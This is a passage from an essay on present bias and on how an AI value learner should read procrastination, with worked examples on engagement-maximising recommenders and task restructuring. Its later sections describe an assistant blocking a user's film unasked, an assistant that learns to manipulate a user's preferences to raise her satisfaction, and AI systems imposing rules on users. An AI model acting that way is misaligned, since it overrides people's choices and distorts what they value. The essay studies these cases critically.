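- The report beats the film only if 0.7 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.9 is more than 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, which it isn't.
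- The film beats the report only if 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 is more than 0.7 × 10 = 7, which it isn't.

The ranking doesn't determine whether the report or the film is better when the report's benefit is between 8 and 11.4, which is exactly where Monday's and Tuesday's selves disagree. If the benefit were above 11.4, the report would rank above the film, but Tuesday's self would write it without help. If it were below 8, the film would rank higher, but nobody would plan to write the report.

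The gap grows with delay. If β is 0.95 and each period is a day, a reward a month away has to be almost five times as large as an immediate one to beat it. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their ranking may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement.

They also consider leaving some choices out. If only binding decisions about the whole future count, the best way to spread ordinary spending over time is the one the first self prefers. This is close to the long-run criterion when the first period is short. But this rule favours the first self partly because nobody can choose what they consumed in the past, so choices can't show what later selves think of the earlier years. Caliendo and Findley's results help because they hold for a wide range of assumptions about how people weigh the past.

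### Full information and the inner rational agent

Many economists would instead ask what the person would choose if they knew all the relevant facts and thought carefully about them. If the person gives tomorrow a weight of 0.7 only because they can't picture it clearly, they would write the report once they could picture it. Any weight above 0.8 makes the weighted benefit of 10 larger than the effort of 8, so they don't need to become perfectly patient. For example, if the 0.7 combines a real weight of 0.9 with the effect of picturing the future unclearly, an informed person gains 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 1 by writing.

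But if the whole 0.7 is a taste for the present, information changes nothing, and the person still chooses the film.

This standard can also correct Monday's ranking. If the person thought the benefit was only 7, they wouldn't plan to write on any day, so no conflict between selves would reveal the mistake. O'Donoghue and Rabin make a similar point about potato chips. People who are too optimistic about the health costs may buy as many as people with present bias do, but they would make the same choice in advance.

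Bernheim and Rangel count a choice as a mistake only if the person misperceives their options when making it and chooses differently when they perceive them correctly. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left and step into traffic coming from the right. They would accept evidence of such mistakes from neuroscience or from a simple test of what the person knew.

Others go further and try to work out what the person would prefer without any errors of reasoning. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call this preference purification. They criticize, among others, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who want to help people choose better by changing how options appear. Sunstein and Thaler describe bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

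Infante and colleagues argue that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. Its advocates assume that removing the errors caused by the shell would leave a consistent set of preferences. Psychologists have described many of the mechanisms behind people's actual choices, but advocates of purification have not described a mental process that would produce the inner agent's preferences. They assume that correct reasoning would make those preferences consistent.

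In one experiment with coffee mugs, students who already had a mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as much. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

They also imagine a man called Joe, whose choices in a cafeteria depend on where the food is on the counter. They give him Einstein's intelligence, an enormous memory, all published information and Gandhi's self-control, and change nothing else about him. They ask whether the position of the cream cake would still affect his choice. If the position affects what he wants rather than how well he reasons, better reasoning may not remove the effect.

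The same could be true of the person with the report. If their β is a taste, then even with unlimited intelligence they would want to write it when asked on Monday and not want to when asked on Tuesday. "Complete self-control" would change what they do on Tuesday only if it means acting on Monday's ranking, which assumes that Monday's ranking is the one that is theirs.

The critique is weaker against factual errors. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for exactly the same electricity has probably made a mistake, because prices can be ranked objectively. Similarly, someone who thinks a ten-hour report will take two hours is wrong about something we can measure. A learner can correct that belief without assuming anything about an inner agent.

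Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions three of Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's criticisms: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of trying to satisfy them. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise, but argue that his response still relies on an inner rational agent.

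A defender could also drop the idea of an inner agent and ask what the actual person would choose if they knew how long the report takes. We can often find out by telling them. The experiments with reminders and waiting periods did something like this. However, well-informed people may still choose differently on Monday and Tuesday, because removing errors can improve both rankings without making them agree.

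### What the person endorses on reflection

People can also form a view about which of their wishes should guide them. One person might think about their evenings and decide they want help keeping to their plans, while another, perhaps after a serious illness, might decide to live for the day and accept the consequences. Even if both have a β of 0.7 and the same report to write, a standard based on reflection would favour writing the report for the first person and watching the film for the second. This standard allows a focus on the present to be part of what a person values, without assuming that it always is.

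Someone who has decided on reflection to live for the day would want their later selves to have the same freedom, whereas someone with ordinary present bias wants an exception only for tonight. On Monday, the first person might still hope to write on Tuesday, but they wouldn't want anyone to hold them to it. People refuse commitments for many reasons, though, so a learner would need evidence of why someone refused before inferring that they had made such a decision.

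The main objection is that reflection also happens at a particular time. If it usually happens on a quiet Sunday, it may simply favour plans over impulses. Bernheim and Rangel argue that a choice about which choices should count is just another choice. We then need a reason to give it authority, and appealing to a higher-level choice starts a regress.

This objection is strongest if reflection means answering one question once. But people can also give reasons, and a learner can check whether they still accept those reasons in different circumstances. If someone gives the same answer on Sunday, just before the film on Tuesday and again on Wednesday, their view doesn't depend on being far from temptation. If their answer changes each time, reflection hasn't produced a single ranking either.

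### Inconsistency and caring too little

Philosophers use the term "bias towards the near" for the tendency to care more about what is closer in time. One objection to this bias is that it makes people inconsistent, because they rank the same outcomes differently as time passes. A separate objection is that it makes them care too little about later parts of their lives.

| Person | Value of writing on Tuesday, judged on Monday | Judged on Tuesday | Weight on a benefit 30 days away |
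| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0.7, δ = 1 | 1.4 | −1 | 0.7 |
| β = 1, δ = 0.7 a day | −0.7 | −1 | 0.00002 |
| β = 1, δ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The person with a δ of 0.7 is consistent but cares almost nothing about next month. Even mild exponential discounting has large effects over a year. O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate that someone who discounts this way and cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow would care roughly 40 times more about today than about the same day next year. A learner that removed the inconsistency by applying tonight's impatience to every day would make the person's neglect of the future much worse.

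Inconsistency alone also doesn't show that the person should write the report. Monday's and Tuesday's rankings conflict, but the person could resolve this by giving up either one. On Monday, they could accept that they would rather watch the film.

Some philosophers doubt that inconsistency of this kind is irrational. *Time consistency and stationarity* describes the view that it is irrational as intuitive but not entirely convincing. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Craig Callender concludes that even the strongest arguments for treating exponential discounting as the rational standard fail.

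A more practical complaint is that others can exploit an inconsistent person. Someone who is naive about their bias might pay 1 unit on Monday to reserve Tuesday evening for the report, then pay 0.5 on Tuesday to cancel, leaving them where they started but 1.5 units poorer. A sophisticated person would foresee the cancellation and refuse to pay on Monday, so the loss in this case comes from inconsistency combined with a false forecast.

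The complaint about caring too little needs a different argument. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He knows exactly how much the agony will hurt, but his preference depends on the day of the week, which seems to give him no reason for it.

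Meghan Sullivan argues in *Time Biases* (2018) that the bias towards the near is arbitrary too. On her view, rational preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences, such as how soon something happens. Someone who accepted this would give Wednesday's benefit its full weight and write the report. They would also reject the consistent discounting of the person with a δ of 0.7, so the argument doesn't rely on anyone changing their mind.

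Defenders of discounting can reply that caring how soon an experience will come is less arbitrary than caring whether it falls on a Tuesday. Parfit himself argued that people who think it is rational to care specially about oneself, but not about the present, need to explain why it can matter who will have an experience but not when they will have it.

Parfit suggested that people might reasonably care less about their later lives as their psychological connections to them weaken. Someone may share few memories, plans and character traits with the person they will be in forty years. Arif Ahmed, in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, thinks the best case for discounting is roughly that there will be less of you around later to enjoy the benefit. But he argues that the standard version can justify only a form of discounting that others could exploit.

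Even if the weakening connections between a person's selves justify some discounting, they can't explain a β of 0.7, because they weaken gradually over years, whereas β lowers the weight sharply between today and tomorrow. To defend that drop, someone would have to argue that the present is special in itself, not only that the distant future matters less. A learner that discounted for weakening connections might give the person's retirement somewhat less weight, but it would still count writing the report on Tuesday as better for them.

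## What a value learner should do while the reading is uncertain

A value learner may have to act before it knows why someone keeps putting off a report. It can still compare its options by estimating how good each would be under each reading, and how likely each reading is.

### An invented example

Suppose an assistant gives a probability of 0.3 to the preference reading, 0.4 to poor foresight and 0.3 to weak self-control. It can leave the person alone, tell them what finishing the report would bring, offer a commitment they are free to refuse, or block the film. The payoffs below are invented, and each is the average effect on the person's welfare compared with leaving them alone.

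| Action | Preference (0.3) | Poor foresight (0.4) | Weak self-control (0.3) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give information | −1 | 6 | −1 | 1.8 |
| Offer optional commitment | −0.5 | −0.5 | 6 | 1.45 |
| Block the film | −10 | 5 | 6 | 0.8 |

Giving information has the highest expected value, although it has a 60% chance of doing slight harm. Blocking the film has a 70% chance of helping a lot, but it ranks third because it does so much damage if the person really wanted the film.

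Blocking is the best choice only if the probability of the preference reading, p, is below about 0.21. If the probabilities of the other two readings stay in the ratio 4 to 3, information is worth 3 − 4p and blocking is worth about 5.4 − 15.4p.

| Probability of the preference reading | Best action |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.21 | Block the film |
| 0.21 to 0.59 | Give information |
| 0.59 to 0.82 | Offer optional commitment |
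| Above 0.82 | Leave alone |

These results depend heavily on the −10, which assumes that tonight's ranking counts if the person prefers the film tonight. Someone who judges welfare by the long-run ranking would replace it with a much smaller loss, or even a gain. If the loss were less than about 6.7, blocking would have the highest expected value in the original example. The assistant therefore needs to judge which ranking counts, as well as why the person is watching the film.

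### Learning from the response

If the assistant could find out which reading was right before acting, it would choose the best action for that reading, and its expected value would be 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.2 instead of 1.8. It can't do that, but it can take a mild action and get some evidence about which reading is right from the person's response.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after getting the information the person starts the report that evening with probability 0.1 under the preference reading, 0.7 under the poor foresight reading and 0.2 under the weak self-control reading. Weighting the original probabilities by the chance of each response gives the following.

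| | Preference | Poor foresight | Weak self-control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before giving information | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| The person starts the report | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| The person watches the film | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

If the person watches the film anyway, offering commitment is now worth 2.0, giving more information 0.3 and blocking −1.0. Someone who simply wanted the film would also have ignored the information, so the failure of the first attempt is not by itself a reason for the assistant to try something stronger.

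A value learner gains less information from offering commitment, because people accept and refuse commitment for many reasons. If people with weak self-control accept 60% of the time and others accept 30% of the time, acceptance raises the probability that a person has weak self-control from 38% to 55%, and refusal lowers it to 26%.

If the assistant blocks the film, it learns very little, because a person with nothing better to do may write the report under any of the readings. The person also can't get the evening back. But they can ignore information or refuse a commitment, and the assistant can stop offering either. A commitment is easy to reverse only if its terms are mild, such as a small penalty that applies for one evening. A year-long contract can be hard to get out of even if the person was free to refuse it.

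Even mild help can have drawbacks. *Reducing Procrastination on Programming Assignments via Optional Early Feedback* (2025) describes a fourth-year computer science course that gave students feedback if they submitted work early. More students started early than in a comparison group, but grades did not differ significantly. Most of the students interviewed described benefits, but a few reported slightly worse mental health. Those who ignored the offer mentioned other deadlines, the lack of marks for using it and confidence in their work. An assistant that assumed they ignored it because they preferred leisure would often have been wrong.

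### When the learner maximises engagement

Many recommender systems learn from what people click on and how long they stay. A system that treats longer use as a sign of greater welfare in effect assigns the preference reading a probability of 1.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can go wrong even if a platform only wants its users to be happy. It compares the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In the paper's model, a person watches a series of clips and has two ways of deciding whether to continue.

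- System 1 is impulsive. After each clip it has a probability p of moving straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.
- System 2 is reflective. It gets to decide only when system 1 doesn't act. After each clip it has a probability q of still being interested. While interested, it gets an average value of v from each clip, but loses W, the value of spending that time elsewhere.

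On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − q) clips. System 1 then keeps the person watching for another p/(1 − p), which bring no benefit and cost W each. This gives

Clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if it expects welfare to be positive. For example, let v be 2 and W be 1.

| Clips on offer | p | q | Clips watched | Welfare |
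| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original selection | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the person will accept | 0.83 | 0.80 | 10 | 0 |

The second and third selections both increase viewing from 5 clips to 9, so the platform can't tell from viewing time that one raised welfare and the other nearly eliminated it. If it keeps making the clips more moreish, viewing rises until welfare reaches zero. Making them any more moreish causes the person to quit, which a platform that treats more viewing as more enjoyment would not predict.

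Removing everything moreish can also leave users worse off than keeping some of it. Suppose moreish clips are also more fun, so the value of each clip is 2 + p. Welfare then peaks at about 6.5, when p is 0.55. Engagement can also be misleading when nobody is being impulsive, as when someone has to sit through a long series of instructional videos because the platform didn't show them a short one that would have been enough.

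Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they wanted to stay. If someone wanted 5 clips and watched 9, the gap of 4 implies that p is 0.8. Platforms can also check whether changes that increase viewing raise or lower the satisfaction people report in surveys. But reducing regretted viewing is a poor goal by itself, because a platform could eliminate it by driving everyone away.

The model treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, so it assumes the self-control reading instead of testing it. If the person is glad to have watched the last four clips, welfare hasn't fallen. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) similarly separates what enriches people from what tempts them, and proposes a recommender that aims for enrichment. This recommender did better than traditional ones in simulations, some of which used real data from the film site MovieLens, but simulated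 users can't show that the method would separate enrichment from temptation in real people.

In July 2026 the European Union issued preliminary findings that autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram breach the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). In the model, autoplay matters most when the content is already moreish.

### How far ahead the user must look

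Users could also try to retrain the algorithm by refusing what tempts them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much foresight this takes. In the model, system 2 decides whether to accept each recommendation, and system 1 decides how long the user stays with it. The algorithm maximises time spent and uses each acceptance or refusal to update its estimate of the user's type.

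Suppose someone wants calm music while they work. Calm music is worth 10 to them at each step. The algorithm recommends songs by their favourite singer, which keep them listening for longer but are worth only 8 because they are distracting. If they refuse these songs, they lose 8 now and gain 2 at every later step, once the algorithm has switched to calm music.

The main result covers users who can't change the algorithm's default, because too many others like what it already recommends. Such a user will refuse the tempting item only if their effective horizon is longer than

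better reward / (better reward − tempting reward)

To turn down any of the algorithm's recommendations, a user here needs an effective horizon of more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 steps. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the user's discount factor per step. If the singer were worth 9.5 instead of 8, the horizon would have to exceed 20 steps. Users with shorter horizons accept whatever the algorithm recommends, so it ends up shaping their behaviour to suit its own objective.

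A button for showing disinterest can help, even if clicking it is a slight nuisance, because it lets system 2 express a view that doesn't depend on how long system 1 keeps listening. If the singer holds the user's attention twice as long as calm music does and clicking lowers the user's utility by 1, the button shortens the required horizon from 5 steps to 3.5.

Shirali's users discount exponentially. If they were present-biased, with a β of 0.7, future gains would count for less and the required horizon in the first example would rise from 5 steps to about 6.7. A naive person whose horizon is between these two figures would keep accepting the singer while planning to refuse next time. The result is purely theoretical, and assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly predicts how they will behave.

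### Rearranging the work

A learner can change the task instead of changing what the person knows or what tempts them. Kleinberg and Oren's *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) represents a task as a network of steps, each requiring some effort. A naive person with present bias chooses the route to the end that seems to take the least effort, counting the next step in full and multiplying the effort of all later steps by β. After each step, they work out the route again. They quit if even the easiest route seems to take more effort than β times the final reward.

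In one example, a student has three weeks to do two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. Finishing the course is worth 16, and β is 1/2, so the student always values the reward at 8.

| Start of week | One project in week 2 and one in week 3 | Both projects in week 3 | What the student does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 + (4 + 4)/2 = 5 | 1 + (1 + 9)/2 = 6 | Waits |
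| 2 | 4 + 4/2 = 6 | 1 + 9/2 = 5.5 | Waits |
| 3 | – | 9 | Quits, because 9 is more than 8 |

If the teacher requires one project by the end of week 2, the student does it, because 6 is less than 8, and then finishes the other. They gain 16 − 9 = 7 overall, instead of wasting two weeks of effort.

Dividing a task into smaller steps can also stop people from quitting. Take a report that requires 8 units of effort and brings a benefit of 10. If people's values of β are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 20% of them will write it in one go. Kleinberg and Oren show that the best division into k steps raises this to

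(1 − effort/benefit)^(1/k)

This is 45% for two steps and 67% for four. With two steps, the first should take about 2.5 units of effort and the second 5.5, because someone deciding whether to start has to consider both. A person with a β of 0.7 would refuse to write the whole report at once, since 8 is more than 7, but would accept the two-step version, because the effort seems to them to be only 2.5 + 0.7 × 5.5 = 6.35 when they decide whether to start.

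However, in this calculation people can only continue or quit. If they can also wait, this person, if naive, would still put off starting, because starting today is worth about 0.7 to them and starting tomorrow looks worth 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4. They would need a deadline for the first step too.

Finding the best changes to a large task can be very hard. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) proves that deciding which options to remove is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) reports that penalties are at least as powerful as removing options, and that a fast method can find approximately the best ones. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) study how to add and remove steps so that a present-biased person completes certain critical ones.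 Their method is efficient when the network of steps branches much like a tree and its routes have few different total costs. Even a tree-like network can be hard if the costs vary a lot. An ordinary report probably has few enough steps for a learner to check every option.

The main example shows a different problem. An engineer has a β of 1/2, so he values a future reward of 36 at 18. His team lead wants him to do a thorough evaluation, but he prefers a shortcut. If she removes the shortcut, he switches to another route that also skips the evaluation. She therefore adds a small step connecting that route to the thorough one.

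| Route | Total cost | How it looks at the start | Engineer's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original shortcut | 22 | 16 | 14 |
| Other easy route | 26 | 18 | 10 |
| Thorough route with the added step | 31 | 20.5 | 5 |

The engineer at first plans to take the other easy route, but partway along it, the added step makes the thorough route look easier. He would never have started if the thorough route had been the only one. The plan gets the evaluation done by exploiting his poor forecast, and it leaves him worse off than the shortcut would have.

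Kleinberg and Oren had already noticed that some arrangements work only because the person expects to take a route they will later reject. They think this may sometimes be harmless, as when someone takes up the violin hoping to become a concert soloist and ends up enjoying it as an amateur. But a learner meant to act on a person's values should be able to explain its plan to that person without making it fail. Dividing up the report would still work after being explained, but the team lead's added step would not.

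### Paternalism

Some people will object that an assistant shouldn't treat an evening spent watching a film as a problem to solve. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks, but doesn't settle, when an AI system may resist someone's short-term preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing.

The invented example partly addresses this objection by giving a large penalty to blocking a film that the person really wanted. But the assistant would still block the film without asking once the probability of the preference reading fell below 0.21. Someone who thinks adults have a right to waste their own evenings will object to this however confident the assistant is. There is also good reason to doubt that confidence, because choices alone reveal little about present bias.

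The assistant could avoid most of the problem by blocking the film only if the person has asked it to. This doesn't resolve cases where the person later withdraws the request. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of a woman who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore this and order fast food. When she first asks, the assistant could find out how she wants it to handle a change of mind. She might choose to have any cancellation take effect the next morning, which would protect her from a passing craving without binding her permanently.

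Leaving people alone is not always neutral. If a video app is about to play the next episode automatically, an assistant that does nothing leaves the app, which may be designed only to maximize viewing time, to influence how the person spends the evening.

Advice can become overbearing too, even when people are free to ignore it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which an AI system told people what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating, gaming and other personal matters. People asked for its permission and often adopted its rules as their own standards without thinking them through. An assistant that reminds someone about a report every night could start to act this way, so it should limit how often it raises the subject.

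### A learner that shapes what it learns

Those conversations can also distort what the assistant learns. If it persuades someone that evenings are for work, and later hears them say so, it may count its own advice as evidence of what they value.

It may even have an incentive to do this. Carroll and colleagues continue the fast-food example with an assistant trained to maximise the woman's future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up truly satisfied. Similarly, an assistant could satisfy a procrastinator by persuading them that the report doesn't matter.

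They compare eight objectives for a system that can influence people's preferences. Six of them could work out as follows for the report.

| Whose evaluation counts | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The person's at each moment | One evening of persuasion pays off on every later evening |
| The person's at the end | Any persuasion is fine if it works |
| The person's at the start | The assistant holds them to an ambition they have since given up for good reasons |
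| The one they would have had without the assistant | The assistant gets no credit for helping them find better goals |
| One that the designers consider correct | The designers may be wrong |
| All the rankings they could come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | The assistant may be able to do almost nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system to pursue, one of which covers the method of Evans and colleagues, which corrects for biases such as hyperbolic discounting. They find that all eight either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Making a system less far-sighted doesn't reliably prevent such influence, because some of it, such as clickbait, brings the system reward immediately.

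*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) accepts that AI systems will change what people want and proposes limits on how they do it. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, but it has to meet five conditions.

1. **Inner coherence.** It shouldn't cause too much conflict between someone's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
2. **Reflective endorsement.** The person should approve of what happened when they look back on it.
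3. **Bounded influence.** It may change their preferences only so much and so fast, compared with some baseline.
4. **Epistemic integrity.** It shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate.
5. **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure it is of what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

The fifth condition supports starting with mild, reversible help. The fourth would let an assistant tell someone that their last three reports each took ten hours, but would not let it exaggerate the consequences of submitting one late. Reflective endorsement is weaker than it sounds, because the person judges the outcome with the preferences they have at the end, which the assistant may have shaped. Bounded influence is meant to prevent this. Kanwal and Tran suggest several ways to measure a change in preferences, but leave open which one to use and how much change is too much.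 They also point out that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's existing path is harmful, as in addiction.

A learner also needs to know why someone's preferences changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI systems should follow some changes and ignore others, for example by giving more weight to answers people reached after considering all the information. An assistant should probably follow the change if someone decides after a long illness that reports matter less, but probably not if they decide this after a month of soothing messages from the assistant.

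The assistant can check for its own influence by staying silent on randomly chosen evenings. If the person writes only right after a message, they may be reacting to pressure or may just need reminding. To find out which, the assistant could compare a plain reminder with a more persuasive message. If only the persuasive one works, and the person later wishes they had watched the film, the assistant shouldn't count those evenings as evidence that they wanted to write.
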